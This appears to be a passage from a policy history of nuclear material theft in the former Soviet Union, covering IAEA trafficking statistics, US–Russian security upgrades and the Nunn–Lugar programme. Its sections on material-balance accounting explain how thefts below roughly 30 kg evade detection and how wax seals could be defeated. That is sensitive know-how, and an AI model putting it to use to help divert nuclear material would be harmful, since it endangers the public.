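Bunn reprints the last detailed list the IAEA published, which covers 18 incidents from 1993 to 2007 that the states concerned had confirmed. Three were accidents, such as a package thrown away by mistake in New Jersey. The 14 HEU entries total about 7.9 kg, of which 7.4 kg, or 94%, came from three seizures in St Petersburg, Prague and Moscow.

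Even if all of this uranium had been 90% enriched, it would have contained about 7 kg of uranium-235, under 30% of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. The plutonium on the list totals about 370 g, less than 5% of the significant quantity of 8 kg.

The list leaves out the theft at Luch, which happened before 1993, and both naval thefts, even though courts had convicted the thieves. These three cases involved 7.8 kg of uranium, almost as much as everything on the list, but most of it was naval material of lower enrichment, so it contained only about 2.9 kg of uranium-235. Together with the material on the list, that makes at most about 10 kg of uranium-235, or two-fifths of a significant quantity. That might be enough for one weapon if the American specialists who thought this official threshold several times too high were right. But the authorities recovered the material in a dozen places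 over 15 years, and there is no sign that one buyer could ever have collected it all.

### The IAEA's newer figures

After 2008 the IAEA stopped publishing its list of individual HEU and plutonium cases. It still releases totals from its Incident and Trafficking Database, set up in 1995, which covers nearly every way radioactive material can escape official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) puts the total at 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Of these, 359, or nearly 8%, were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. The intent was unclear in another 24%, and 68% had no likely link to trafficking. Only 14% of incidents involved nuclear material, and most of that material could not be used in a bomb.

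For 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents to the IAEA, up from 147 for 2024. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) attributes the rise to states reporting older incidents late. The IAEA (2025) judged only three of the 2024 incidents likely to be trafficking or malicious use. Nuclear Engineering International reports that incidents with nuclear material are still declining and that confirmed trafficking is rare, mostly opportunistic and usually small in scale.

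Almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database happened during authorised shipments, but this figure has little to do with the Soviet cases. The stolen item was usually a radioactive source from industry or medicine, which a thief may take for its scrap value. Smirnov and the naval thieves took uranium from the places where it was made, used or stored.

The available breakdown by material runs to the end of 2018, when the IAEA (2019) had counted 285 incidents of confirmed or likely trafficking, 12 involving HEU and two involving plutonium. Another three HEU cases were of uncertain intent, and 18 others had no link to trafficking, several of them shipments of contaminated scrap metal. Bunn's reprinted list contains 11 deliberate HEU cases up to 2007, and cases in Georgia in 2010 and Moldova in 2011 bring the total to 13. If the IAEA classified cases the same way, states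 can have confirmed at most two or three more by the end of 2018.

That last step depends on states voluntarily reporting what they find. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, points out that governments may report late or not at all, and that the IAEA counts only incidents that the state concerned has confirmed. Researchers who also include unconfirmed reports get somewhat higher numbers. Zaitseva and Steinhausler, using a database built at Stanford University, found 25 highly credible incidents involving weapons-usable material. Bunn puts the number of well-documented thefts at about 20, and adds that the US government secretly regards a significant number of others as confirmed.

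### From known thefts to unknown ones

If every theft has the same chance, p, of being discovered, and 20 thefts are known, the best estimate of the true number is 20 divided by p. That gives 40 thefts at p = 0.5 and 200 at p = 0.1. The same division works for quantities if the undiscovered thefts were about the same size as the known ones. The authorities have recovered at most about 10 kg of uranium-235. At p = 0.5, another 10 kg would still be missing, less than half a significant quantity. At p = 0.1, 90 kg would be missing, more than three significant quantities. The size of the danger therefore depends almost entirely on p, which nobody knows.

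Estimating p requires a second list of thefts, compiled independently of the police. An owner's inventory checks could in principle provide one. If they showed that material had gone missing ten times, and police had caught the thief in five of those cases, p would be about 0.5. But Soviet plants had tolerated losses and kept material off the books, so a shortage was not proof of theft, and material could be stolen without a shortage appearing in the records.

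The known cases suggest that owners often failed to notice thefts. None of Ewell's seven accounts of how the authorities recovered the material starts with a stock check. Two involve police stings, and the others involve an arrest over equipment, a search for something else, a co-worker's report, an anonymous tip and a quick arrest by security forces. The navy may well have noticed its losses, and the arrest on the day of the theft at Andreeva Guba suggests somebody there was alert. But Ewell could not confirm where the material came from in the four cases outside Russia, so no institute seems to have publicly claimed it.

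An inventory can reveal the theft of items that can be counted. In 1992 thieves took a complete 280 kg fuel assembly from the Ignalina power station in Lithuania, and a routine inventory exposed the loss in 1993. The assembly contained ordinary reactor fuel, which is too weakly enriched for a bomb. Police were still finding pieces of it in 1996, and in June 1997 a former guard turned himself in and said the thieves had sold some of it and buried the rest.

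Well-funded nuclear programmes have accounting gaps too. In 1996 the US Department of Energy listed 2.8 tonnes of American plutonium as unaccounted for, and later 3.2 tonnes of HEU, enough together for hundreds of bombs. Bunn thinks it very likely that none was stolen and that the gaps came from waste and overestimates of how much the plants had made. But he says the accounting was too poor for anyone ever to be sure.

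The figure of 20 also has problems, because the number of seizures can differ from the number of thefts. The Landshut and Prague seizures may have come from a single theft. The two Munich entries on the IAEA's list also come from a single theft, since one is a small sample of the plutonium seized at the airport two weeks later. Smirnov counts as one thief but must have walked out with uranium many times.

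Assuming that every theft has the same probability p of coming to light is also unrealistic. An amateur who asks his brother's colleague to find him a customer is much more likely to be caught than a manager who has a buyer before he steals anything. If nine-tenths of amateur thefts came to light, the 20 known thefts could all be by amateurs, out of a total of 22. We could then infer almost nothing from them about the number of professional thefts, which might be zero or 50.

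Governments add a further delay by keeping some cases to themselves. In her article, Ewell tried to explain why no significant case had surfaced since Prague in December 1994. Her hopeful explanations included greater public awareness and better security, funded largely by American money. Her pessimistic ones included more skilful smugglers, old material that was still hidden, and government secrecy. The last explanation was at least partly right, because the IAEA's later list includes the 1.7 kg theft in Moscow from June 1995. The apparent lull was therefore partly due to a lack of publicity, although the known amounts did fall sharply after that summer.

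### Is there a black market?

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, was in Moscow during the August 1991 coup. Within weeks he wrote to General Colin Powell, then the top American military officer, to warn that the breakup of the Soviet Union could lead to a loss of control over nuclear weapons, according to *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017). Allison and Bunn think the later seizures revealed only part of a larger problem. Sceptics such as the political scientist John Mueller argue that the same cases involved amateur thieves and police stings, but no buyers.

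As sceptics argue, most of the thieves were amateurs. Smirnov did not know whether anyone would want the uranium he stole, and the Sevmorput thieves depended on a relative's workplace contacts. The IAEA calls many trafficking cases "amateur" or opportunistic and says the usual motive is money. The number of successful sales is unknown in its public figures, so the agency finds it hard to describe a market.

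The argument about stings is weaker. After the Munich case, Germans protested that intelligence officers had let plutonium travel on a passenger flight, and parliament opened an inquiry. Russian officials said that Western agents were creating an artificial market, and Gennady Yevstafyev of the foreign intelligence service called the affair a provocation. They may have been right about Munich, where the prospect of a rich customer could have encouraged someone to obtain the plutonium. But only two of Ewell's seven cases were stings, and neither produced more than a gram of HEU. The police had not asked Smirnov or the naval thieves to steal.

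The stings also made the problem harder to measure. Ewell thought that after the scandal Western agencies had less reason to follow up leads or publicise what they found, and some sources said that agents had turned away nuclear material. If so, p fell after 1994, and the drop in seizures is weaker evidence than it seems.

Sellers often claim that their sample comes from a bigger stock, and in 1994 this was true at least once and probably twice. The Munich sample led to 363 g of plutonium, and the Landshut uranium seems to have come from the same stock as the 2.7 kg in Prague. The claim of 9 kg in Moldova may have been a bluff, but it was not absurd given the 1994 cases.

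Ewell's best evidence for a more professional trade comes from materials that could not be used in a bomb. At the Mayak complex in the Urals, the director of an isotope factory had his staff falsify customs papers, and the factory illegally exported radioactive iridium to a British company for at least two years. Customs officers noticed only because one shipment went through St Petersburg, where inspectors were more experienced than those at the local post. A court gave the director six years' probation. The prosecutor asked for a harsher sentence, but a higher court reduced the probation to four years.

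The other case was at the Ulba metallurgy plant in Kazakhstan, where a former employee recruited middle-ranking staff to steal 146 kg of low-enriched uranium and hundreds of kilograms of thorium. A second group in Russia, which included a former customs officer, found the customers. They sold radioactive material to a Turkish citizen and to someone described as Korean before the Russian security services caught them. So people in the nuclear industry could organise large thefts, smuggle the material across a border and find buyers. Neither case involved bomb material, which the managers might have guarded more carefully or been more afraid to touch. But customs would have found HEU harder to detect than the iridium, because HEU gives off less radiation than many isotopes.

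The sceptics' best argument is that no state or terrorist group is known to have bought enough stolen Soviet material for a bomb, and nobody has set off a bomb made from it. But stolen uranium, unlike a warhead, does not deteriorate in hiding. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so highly enriched uranium buried in 1992 is as useful now as it was then. The absence of an explosion is therefore better evidence that buyers were scarce than that little was stolen.

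Allison and Bunn are probably right that more thefts took place than anyone has documented. Russia kept quiet for years about thefts it had solved, and several of the thieves were caught by accident. But the kilogram-sized thefts averaged about 2.5 kg, so a buyer who wanted a significant quantity would have needed the material from ten or more of them, or from one far larger theft. No known evidence shows a buyer collecting material on that scale.

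### Turmoil or slow decay

Bunn argues in his survey of nuclear security that the real thefts "have not occurred in the midst of political turmoil". He blames complacency, meaning the belief that nuclear terrorism is not a serious threat and that existing security is good enough. In his view, countries improve their security after a shock and then slowly let it weaken.

Bunn's main example is the United States, which was rich and politically stable. In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission set no security rules for private companies that held bomb material, because it assumed they would look after something so valuable. A plutonium plant at West Valley, New York, had one guard during the day and none at night. In the mid-1960s hundreds of kilograms of HEU seemed to be missing from NUMEC, a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks senior managers probably stole a large amount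 of it for Israel, though he doubts anyone will ever know for sure. If he is right, that theft was many times larger than all the Soviet seizures combined.

The dates of the Soviet cases offer a partial test of Bunn's claim. Smirnov started stealing five months after the Soviet Union dissolved and nine months after the coup. The naval thefts came in July and November 1993, before and after Yeltsin sent tanks against the Russian parliament in October. None of the three happened during a crisis in the capital, which supports Bunn. But Ewell could date only these three of her seven cases, so nobody can say whether the thefts behind the other four (Tengen, Landshut, Munich and Prague) happened during a crisis.

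All the known kilogram-sized thefts from the former Soviet Union came to light between October 1992 and June 1995. Complacency alone does not explain this timing, because officials had been complacent about poor accounting and the lack of detectors for decades. The collapse added unpaid wages, a weaker secret police and open borders. Censorship before 1991 and secrecy later must exaggerate the cluster to some extent, but they are unlikely to have created it.

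So Bunn is right to separate theft from moments of crisis, but his conclusion fits the United States better than Russia. The Soviet breakdown lasted for years, and the thefts happened during its slow part, after the coup had failed and the emergency seemed to be over. A few days of chaos might help an armed gang, but Smirnov could take his uranium only because he had five quiet months and his employer did not notice.

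## Site inspections and the repair of security at nuclear facilities

Smirnov's five months of undetected theft showed that one institute guarded its uranium badly, but not whether others did too. Foreigners began to find out in 1992, when Russian nuclear laboratories first admitted a few American scientists. Bunn writes that no foreigner had by then visited a Russian warhead store or many of the buildings that held plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

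### What visitors found

Over the next two years visitors saw crumbling walls, broken alarms and overgrown fences with large holes in them. The American embassy in Moscow sent home a cable titled "Holes in the Fences". Staff often kept bomb material in lockers with padlocks that a thief could snap with a bolt cutter. They sealed containers with stamped wax or clay, so any worker with an authorised stamp could break the seal, take some of the contents and reseal the container. Paper records listed thousands of containers, but in many cases nobody had checked for decades that the material was still there.

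The best-known example is Building 116 at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research centre in Moscow. According to Stern, it held 70 kg of HEU, which scientists used as fuel in low-power tests of a model space reactor. A 1994 photograph shows the fence so overgrown that it is hard to see. Bunn writes that a guard with a pistol waved staff in with few checks, while Caitlin Talmadge, in *Striking a Balance* (2005), describes an unarmed night watchman. The two accounts may refer to different shifts. Nothing at the exit would have detected uranium carried out in a pocket.

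In late 1994 a committee of the American intelligence agencies concluded that no nuclear facility in the former Soviet Union had adequate safeguards and security. Americans had by then been inside only a small number of the buildings, so the committee must have relied partly on inference and secret sources. Later visits supported its conclusion. Bunn reports that wherever American experts gained access, they and the Russian security staff generally agreed on a long list of repairs. The Russian staff had a reason to agree, since the Americans would pay for the work, but they were also admitting to foreigners that their own sites were vulnerable.

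### What accounting can detect

A visitor can see a hole in a fence, but to find out whether uranium is missing, a plant has to calculate a material balance. It adds what arrived during the year to what it held at the start, then subtracts what left, what went to waste and what remains at the end. The difference, which specialists call "material unaccounted for", would be zero with perfect measurements and no theft. In practice it almost never is, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error.

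Suppose a plant processes 2,000 kg of HEU a year, and measurement errors give its yearly balance a standard error of 0.5% of that, or 10 kg. If nobody steals anything, the balance will be within 10 kg of zero in about two years out of three, and within 20 kg in about 19 years out of 20.

The manager has to decide how large a shortage justifies an investigation. If he investigates every shortage above 16.5 kg, he will raise a false alarm about once in 20 years, but he will have a 95% chance of noticing a theft only if it is about 33 kg or more. If he waits for a shortage of 30 kg, he will almost never raise a false alarm, but he will miss half of all 30 kg thefts. So the plant cannot reliably tell a loss below about 30 kg from noise. That much weapons-grade uranium contains 27 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity. The same weight of plutonium would be nearly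 four significant quantities.

Small thefts are almost impossible to detect in such a plant. If Smirnov had taken his 1.5 kg from it, he would have raised the chance of an alarm that year from 5% to about 7%. If a thief took 10 kg every year, an accountant who added up the yearly balances would need about 11 years to have a 95% chance of noticing. That assumes the measurement errors are independent from year to year. Adding up more years does not help if a scale always reads slightly wrong.

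Plants can detect smaller losses by calculating the balance more often. In one month the same plant would process about 167 kg, and an error of 0.5% would be only 0.8 kg, so the manager could detect a sudden loss of about 3 kg. But staff would have to measure everything in the building each time, including whatever had stuck in pipes and vessels, and the error in that measurement does not shrink when the period is shorter.

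Soviet plants that had not measured their inputs could not calculate a balance. Several officials told Stern that Smirnov had known the limit on "allowed losses" at Luch and had stayed below it. A Minatom official told her that nobody in the country knew how to conduct a thorough inventory, because nobody had ever done one.

Staff cannot count powders and liquids as they count warheads, so a detector at the door is often more useful than a ledger. It can pick up an amount too small to distinguish from the yearly accounting error.

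### Two years of failed talks

In 1992 Washington offered to help improve nuclear security, but Russian officials at first refused access to any site with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, even a civilian one. Many of them had spent their careers keeping American spies out. Negotiations were also slow. An American official quoted by Talmadge said that messages went through a few diplomats who worked from notes agreed between several departments, which allowed about one significant exchange every few months.

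In September 1993 the two governments agreed to improve security on one production line at the Elektrostal fuel plant. The line handled only low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb, and the agreement left out the thousands of kilograms of HEU elsewhere on the site. The American side hoped that success there would lead to securing the rest of the site. Stern reports that by June 1995 the American side had spent only about $1.5 million of the $30 million allocated for this work.

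Talks with the other new states went better, because they wanted help and had little interest in protecting Soviet secrets. They also had far fewer sites. By 1998 nearly all the former Soviet facilities outside Russia that held bomb material had modern security systems.

In early 1994 American officials tried two new approaches to Russia. Under one, the "quick fix", Russia would name its five to ten most vulnerable facilities and the United States would pay to repair them. Russian negotiators quickly rejected this. Bunn, who admits that the idea was largely his, thinks they took it as a demand to reveal embarrassing security problems to possible spies while American companies got the money.

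The other approach was an exchange of visits. The Americans showed Russian experts how they protected plutonium in a civilian area of Hanford, a plutonium site in Washington state, and American experts then visited a similar store at the Mayak complex in the Urals. Frank von Hippel, then a White House official, had helped suggest the exchange and led the American group. Mayak's security chief told the visitors he had orders to show them exactly as much as the Russians had seen at Hanford. The exchange helped bring more sites with plutonium and HEU into the talks. But reciprocity also limited access. When repairs at Mayak began in 1996, Russia kept Americans out of areas equivalent to those the Russians had not seen at Hanford.

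### The lab-to-lab programme

The breakthrough came from American and Soviet weapons scientists who had met in the 1980s during joint experiments on verifying arms control. In early 1992 the heads of each side's main weapons laboratories visited each other. That October Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, signed a contract with Arzamas-16 for joint experiments in basic physics. The US Department of Energy told its laboratories to keep to pure science because diplomats were already dealing with security.

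In April 1994, when the diplomats were making little progress, the department's new under-secretary, Charles Curtis, told Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, to go ahead with security work. The Russian scientists got Moscow's approval after a weekend of telephone calls. Within six weeks Hecker was signing contracts at Arzamas-16. He also signed contracts with Chelyabinsk-70, the second Russian weapons laboratory, and with the Kurchatov Institute.

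By the end of the year Building 116 had new fences, cameras, intrusion sensors, a vault for the uranium and detectors at the exits. Together with the first work at Arzamas-16, this had cost less than $2 million. Staff from nuclear sites all over Russia came to see the new system in February 1995. Mikhailov, the atomic minister, moved the demonstration equipment to his office and showed it to hundreds of officials. Rose Gottemoeller, then on the staff of the US National Security Council, said Minatom suddenly began approaching the Americans, who until then had been the ones seeking cooperation.

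Bunn attributes the difference to incentives. The officials in the formal talks gained nothing from a better fence in Siberia, but could lose their careers if the project exposed a secret or the money disappeared. The scientists at the Russian sites got money, interesting work and the respect of American colleagues, so they lobbied their own government. The scientists also involved the security service, the FSB, early in the planning, which made it less likely to block a project later.

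The clearest comparison comes from the physics institute at Obninsk, the probable source of the uranium seized in Prague. When Stern was writing, it was the only site where both programmes operated. Engineers there unanimously preferred the laboratories' programme because it had let them switch to a better supplier mid-project, which the other programme's rules did not allow. Both programmes brought them money, so they had no obvious financial reason to favour one.

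The test reactors at Obninsk used thousands of small disks of plutonium and HEU that a worker could easily have carried out. To prevent theft, staff boarded up surplus doors and installed others that checked each person's pass and weight. They also put in cameras and a detector at the exit, and nobody could enter the plutonium store alone.

### Rapid and comprehensive upgrades

The programme later divided the work at each site into two phases. Rapid upgrades were simple measures that quickly made theft harder. Workers bricked up windows, fitted steel doors and better locks, put material in cages and installed detectors at exits. Managers required two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material. Comprehensive upgrades added motion sensors, cameras linked to a central alarm station, and computerised accounts of the material.

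At Mayak, the contractors laid interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Each container also got a bar code and a seal that would show tampering. The blocks could not stop a determined thief but would delay one long enough for guards to respond to the alarms.

The designers had to choose which thieves to plan for. Bunn says they typically planned for one insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders, or both working together. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, describes a lower standard. It says the department gave priority to stopping non-violent employees and small groups of criminals over violent employees and terrorists with explosives, so that its budget would cover more material. That was a reasonable choice for the 1990s, when every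 known thief was of the first kind. It looked less safe after October 2002, when about 40 armed terrorists seized a Moscow theatre. A Russian state newspaper reported that they had considered attacking the Kurchatov Institute instead.

### Headquarters takes over

The laboratories' freedom did not last. In 1995 a study that Bunn directed recommended that the two governments write a joint report on nuclear security for their presidents to approve. The joint report was also largely his idea, and he now calls it a mistake. In drafting it, officials revealed the laboratories' plans to the whole Russian bureaucracy before the Russian scientists could win support for them. Opponents removed the most important part, work at the four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads. By the following winter the FSB had much tighter control over the programme.

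Most of the programme's senior American supporters left the government around the beginning of 1997. Mid-level officials at the Energy Department then merged the two programmes and moved negotiations back to government level. They had some good reasons. They thought the laboratories chose projects haphazardly, favoured their own products and sometimes paid for work that improved relations more than security. They also feared that one damning audit could destroy support in Congress.

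The department wrote standards for Russian sites without consulting any Russians, and kept the standards secret from its Russian partners. An all-American team then reviewed existing projects against these standards, and the department cancelled some contracts that did not meet them.

The Russian navy avoided most of this. From the start it insisted on working with a small, fixed group of American laboratory experts, and it used the Kurchatov Institute, which had long worked on its reactors, to organise the projects. Russians designed the systems and used mostly Russian equipment. Work at a naval site usually finished within 18 to 24 months of the first American visit. The largest store of fresh naval fuel, at Severomorsk in the Arctic, was among the first sites. By early 2001 the Americans had access to every building with naval fuel, and work had begun at 41 of the navy's 42 warhead sites.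 At the nuclear weapons laboratories, Americans had no access to 73% of the buildings.

### The 1999 dispute over access

The Energy Department wanted to see what it was paying for, but Russian law barred foreigners from some buildings. In 1995 the laboratories had negotiated a compromise they called "assurances", under which the Americans would receive, in place of visits, photographs and videotapes of the installed equipment, records of its operation and certificates signed by senior Russian officials. In the winter of 1997–98 the two governments agreed in writing to use this method at the warhead plants.

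The department's review team objected that it could not judge the work without inspecting it. In 1999 an internal audit found that lack of access reduced confidence that the upgrades were necessary and properly used, although it listed other ways of checking. That September the department announced it would sign no new contracts at sites that did not grant access. This affected the six most sensitive sites, the two weapons laboratories and the four warhead plants. The next month the two countries signed an agreement that explicitly accepted assurances, but the department did not act on it.

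Bunn calls the decision a betrayal of the Russian experts who had defended the compromise to their own security service. It came just as Vladimir Putin, a former head of the FSB, became prime minister. A new agreement in 2001 limited visits to people whom Russia had vetted in advance, and the Americans then slowly gained access to most other buildings. But in early 2006 the only American-funded equipment at the warhead plants was still a set of exit detectors from the laboratories' programme.

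Engineers have since proposed stronger forms of assurance. A camera could record its satellite position in each photograph to prove where it was taken, but this would not work where the location is secret. American and Russian experts have built and tested a device that measures a sealed container and reports only whether its contents match a nuclear weapon. The two sides could also exchange encrypted lists of warheads and unlock one entry at a time for inspection.

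The Pentagon used people instead of devices to verify warhead shipments. Russians with Russian security clearances, employed by American contractors, rode the trains and certified that the cargo had reached the right place. This worked until the two sides disagreed about whether the United States had also paid to move weapons that were still in service. All these methods can show that something exists or has arrived, but not whether staff use it properly, such as by keeping a new door shut.

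### How much the programme covered

The table shows the share of buildings, and of bomb material outside warheads, that had received security upgrades. The buildings counted as having rapid upgrades include those that later received comprehensive ones.

| Date | Area | At least rapid upgrades | Comprehensive upgrades | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Russia | 46% of buildings, 32% of material | 32% of buildings, 14% of material | GAO |
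| September 2005 | Former Soviet Union | 75% of buildings, 49% of material | 54% of buildings, 29% of material | Bunn |

In 2005, a quarter of the buildings still lacked rapid upgrades, and they held just over half of the material. On average, each held about three times as much as a building that had been through this first phase. Most were at large weapons sites, which were probably among the better guarded.

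The percentages for material depend on an uncertain total. The department used a figure of about 600 tonnes, but *Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex* says this could be off by around 300 tonnes, because Russia had never made a detailed national inventory. If the true total was 900 tonnes and all the extra material was in buildings without upgrades, the 49% would fall to about a third.

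The department also measured its success generously. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that the department counted buildings as "secure" after only limited upgrades, and that it still had no access to two sites with very large amounts of material. Security had improved at 62 warhead sites by then. The latest official review, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), says that the work was still incomplete when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and cooperation largely stopped. According to HSToday, a trade publication that summarised the review, the department had not finished all the planned site upgrades or all its work on national systems, such as the protection of material in transit.

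The security upgrades came too late to explain why kilogram-sized seizures stopped after June 1995. Ewell counts only 19 sites with cooperation agreements in 1995, and the work at Luch, where Smirnov had stolen uranium, was due to finish at the end of 1996. The upgrades may well have prevented later thefts, since Bunn says that by 2006 one person could no longer easily remove material undetected.

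### Why progress slowed

Bunn and Talmadge both blame the shift of control from scientists to officials, but their accounts are not independent. Bunn was one of the officials involved. Talmadge used information from him and thanks him for his advice, and Bunn praises her article in his own. Much of her evidence comes from interviews with participants, who often had their own positions to defend.

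Talmadge presents evidence against a rival explanation, that progress slowed because governments did the easy jobs first and only the hard ones remained. She points out that the laboratories began with Arzamas-16, one of the most secret places in Russia, and that after 1997 progress slowed at easy sites as well as difficult ones. The naval programme kept making progress at very sensitive bases. She concludes that cooperation works when officials set goals and find money while scientists plan and carry out the projects.

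The coverage figures suggest that the rival explanation is partly right. Access to a secret city did not necessarily bring access to its most important buildings, and the buildings finished first held much less material than the rest. An earlier GAO review, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (March 2000), likewise found that most of the 113 buildings with new systems contained only small amounts of material.

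The naval comparison is the best evidence that management mattered, because the navy's sites were also secret and the navy faced the same FSB. But the navy was a single owner, and its powerful admirals wanted the help. The warhead plants belonged to Minatom, and Russian law closed them to foreigners. Returning to the laboratories' methods would probably have sped up work at ordinary sites, but nobody can know whether it would have opened the warhead plants.

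Bunn is less confident than Talmadge that scientists could have continued to lead the work. He thinks working from the bottom up is most likely to succeed in a country in upheaval, as Russia was in 1992, or on small jobs that are not very secret. Once the Russian state had recovered, he argues, only the presidents could remove the remaining obstacles. After Bush and Putin endorsed faster work at a summit in Bratislava in February 2005, Russia offered access to more warhead sites. Bunn's account fits the dates better than an explanation based only on American management, since the FSB began tightening its control in 1995, before the Energy Department took authority away from the laboratories.

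### Inspectors who pay, and what happens when they leave

A donor's inspectors see only the buildings the host allows, on days both sides have arranged. GAO's auditors visited nine Russian sites for their 2001 report and found strong doors and working cameras and alarms. At one site, they also found the gate to a building with nuclear material open and unguarded. The open gate is stronger evidence than the working equipment, because a site has every reason to look its best for visitors who might pay for more equipment. The auditors also relied on the department's review team, which mostly read documents and talked to the people who had installed the systems. That team judged that the work was reducing the risk of theft at 22 of the 30 sites it reviewed, but the department had no way to monitor whether the systems kept working.

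Inspectors cannot determine how much material was stolen before they arrived, because the old records contain no reliable figures to compare with the current stock. The inspections of the 1990s therefore provided good evidence that theft would have been easy, but little about how often it had happened.

In 1998 a financial crisis in Russia showed how much the new equipment depended on ordinary budgets. Some unpaid guards left their posts to look for food. Alarms at some sites lost power because nobody had paid the electricity bill. The Energy Department sent warm uniforms and backup generators, then started a longer programme to train staff, help write regulations and support Russian companies that could maintain the equipment.

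By 2005 Russia had a budget surplus and paid its nuclear workers on time, but it still spent too little on security. The commander of the interior troops in the Moscow district said that only seven of the critical sites his men guarded had properly maintained systems, while 39 had "serious shortcomings". The head of the company that installed security equipment for the atomic industry put funding at 30% of what was needed. Some guards patrolled without ammunition, and staff propped open security doors for convenience. Many officials did not believe that terrorists could build a bomb, so they saw little reason to spend more.

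American law required Russia to take over maintenance of the security systems by January 2013. GAO warned in December 2010 that this was unlikely to happen on time, and cooperation ended in late 2014 with some of the work unfinished. GAO's 2020 review found that the sites had generally become better at maintaining their systems by the time cooperation ended, but that little was known about their condition since. In a GAO podcast on *Russian Nuclear Material Safety* (2020), David Trimble mentioned a concern that Russia may pay too little attention to the threat from insiders. ExchangeMonitor's *Future Nonprolieration Partnerships With Russia Will be Different, if Any Exist* (2020) reports GAO's view that any new cooperation would mostly be training and information sharing, so the United States would probably not pay for upgrades at the sites again.

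## Laws, budgets and audits of the Nunn–Lugar programme

The first attempt to pass the law that paid for the new fences and exit detectors in Russia failed. Senator Sam Nunn visited Moscow in September 1991, days after the coup, and returned convinced that the United States and the Soviet Union had "a huge, huge security problem". Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, already wanted to send the Soviet Union $1 billion in humanitarian aid, and Nunn persuaded him to add money for dismantling nuclear weapons. But many members of Congress opposed any aid to Moscow, and Nunn withdrew the bill on 13 November.

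Nunn then recruited Richard Lugar, a Republican. On 19 November Ashton Carter briefed the two senators on the Harvard study of what a Soviet collapse might do to the arsenal, and two days later Carter and Nunn made the same case to 16 senators from both parties over breakfast. According to Budjeryn and colleagues, the Senate passed the new version of the bill before the end of the month by 86 votes to 8. President Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

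The law allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union or its successors move, store, safeguard and destroy Soviet weapons. It could spend another $100 million on transporting food and medicine. Viktor Mikhailov, then a Soviet deputy minister, had asked for the same $400 million when he visited Washington in October. He said that storage alone for the 15,000 warheads due for dismantling would cost $2 billion.

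Newman (2001), in *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, argues that Congress was decisive in creating the programme. The dates support this view, since Bush had suggested technical cooperation to Gorbachev in September, but the money came from the senators.

### Why the money moved slowly

Congress had allowed the Pentagon to spend $400 million but gave it no new money. The Pentagon had to use existing defence accounts, mainly those for operations and maintenance, and the law barred it from taking money from anything essential to military readiness, such as training. Congress used the same method the next year. Having to take money from American military programmes to help a recent enemy probably made officials slower to act.

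The law also attached conditions. Before a country could receive help with destroying weapons, the president had to certify that it was committed to:

- spending substantial resources of its own on destroying weapons
- avoiding military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed
- keeping material from dismantled warheads out of new ones
- helping the United States to verify the destruction
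- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights

These conditions were hard to certify for Russia in the 1990s. In December 1991 a Pentagon lawyer worked out a way to meet the requirement, and successive administrations relied on it for years. But in April 2002 President George W. Bush could not certify that Russia was complying with its existing agreements, and all new projects there stopped. Congress abolished the requirement in 2007.

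Under a buy-American clause, the work was to use American technology and technicians as far as feasible. This probably made the law easier to defend in Congress, but it also sent large projects to American companies, which had to learn to work in Russia. The Pentagon had to give Congress 15 days' notice before committing funds to any project.

Each recipient also had to sign a general "umbrella" agreement, then a separate agreement for each project. Russia signed its umbrella agreement in June 1992, Belarus in October 1992, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan only in late 1993. Some Soviet officials were in no hurry either. At talks in November 1991, Sergei Zelentsov, chief engineer of the directorate that guarded the warheads, doubted that his country needed American help.

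The first delivery, 200 sets of armoured blankets from American army depots in Europe, reached Moscow in July 1992. The blankets protect warheads in transit. The last tactical weapons had left Ukraine two months earlier, so Newman treats the return of the tactical weapons as outside the programme.

### What it cost and what it destroyed

The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* puts the Pentagon's share at $300–400 million a year from 1992 to 1998. The budget rose after the Russian financial crisis of August 1998, to $475.5 million in 2000. By then the Energy and State departments were running parts of the effort. *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Christoff 2003), gives a total of $6.4 billion for all three departments.

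In June 2002 the G8, a group of large economies that included Russia, launched the Global Partnership at Kananaskis, Canada. Its members promised $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States, to secure and destroy weapons of mass destruction, starting in Russia. They extended the partnership in 2011 but promised no further sum. American spending peaked later than the Russian emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015) reports about $1.65 billion for 2013, but by then the programmes operated in many countries and much of the work concerned dangerous germs.

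By 2002 the Pentagon had helped destroy 24 nuclear missile submarines, 44 long-range bombers and 395 intercontinental missiles. Later counts reached 27 submarines, 128 bombers, 537 land-based missiles, 496 submarine-launched missiles and 459 silos. On its public scorecard, Lugar's office eventually credited the programme with deactivating about 7,600 strategic warheads. Deactivating a warhead meant taking it off its missile or bomber. Russia then dismantled or stored it without American observers.

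Christoff attributes the progress on missiles to the fairly open access Russia gave the Americans and to a goal both sides had already agreed on in START, which obliged Russia to cut its missiles and bombers from 2,100 to 1,600. The programme therefore mostly helped Russia meet an existing commitment faster.

The programme probably made more difference in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Ukraine's last SS-19 missile left its silo in June 1998, and contractors had destroyed all 46 of its SS-24 silos by 2001. Newman points out that such demolition made it expensive and slow for either country to reverse its decision to renounce nuclear weapons. Belarus cooperated less after Alexander Lukashenko became president in 1994, and projects there had collapsed by 1997, after the last warheads had left.

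### Project Sapphire

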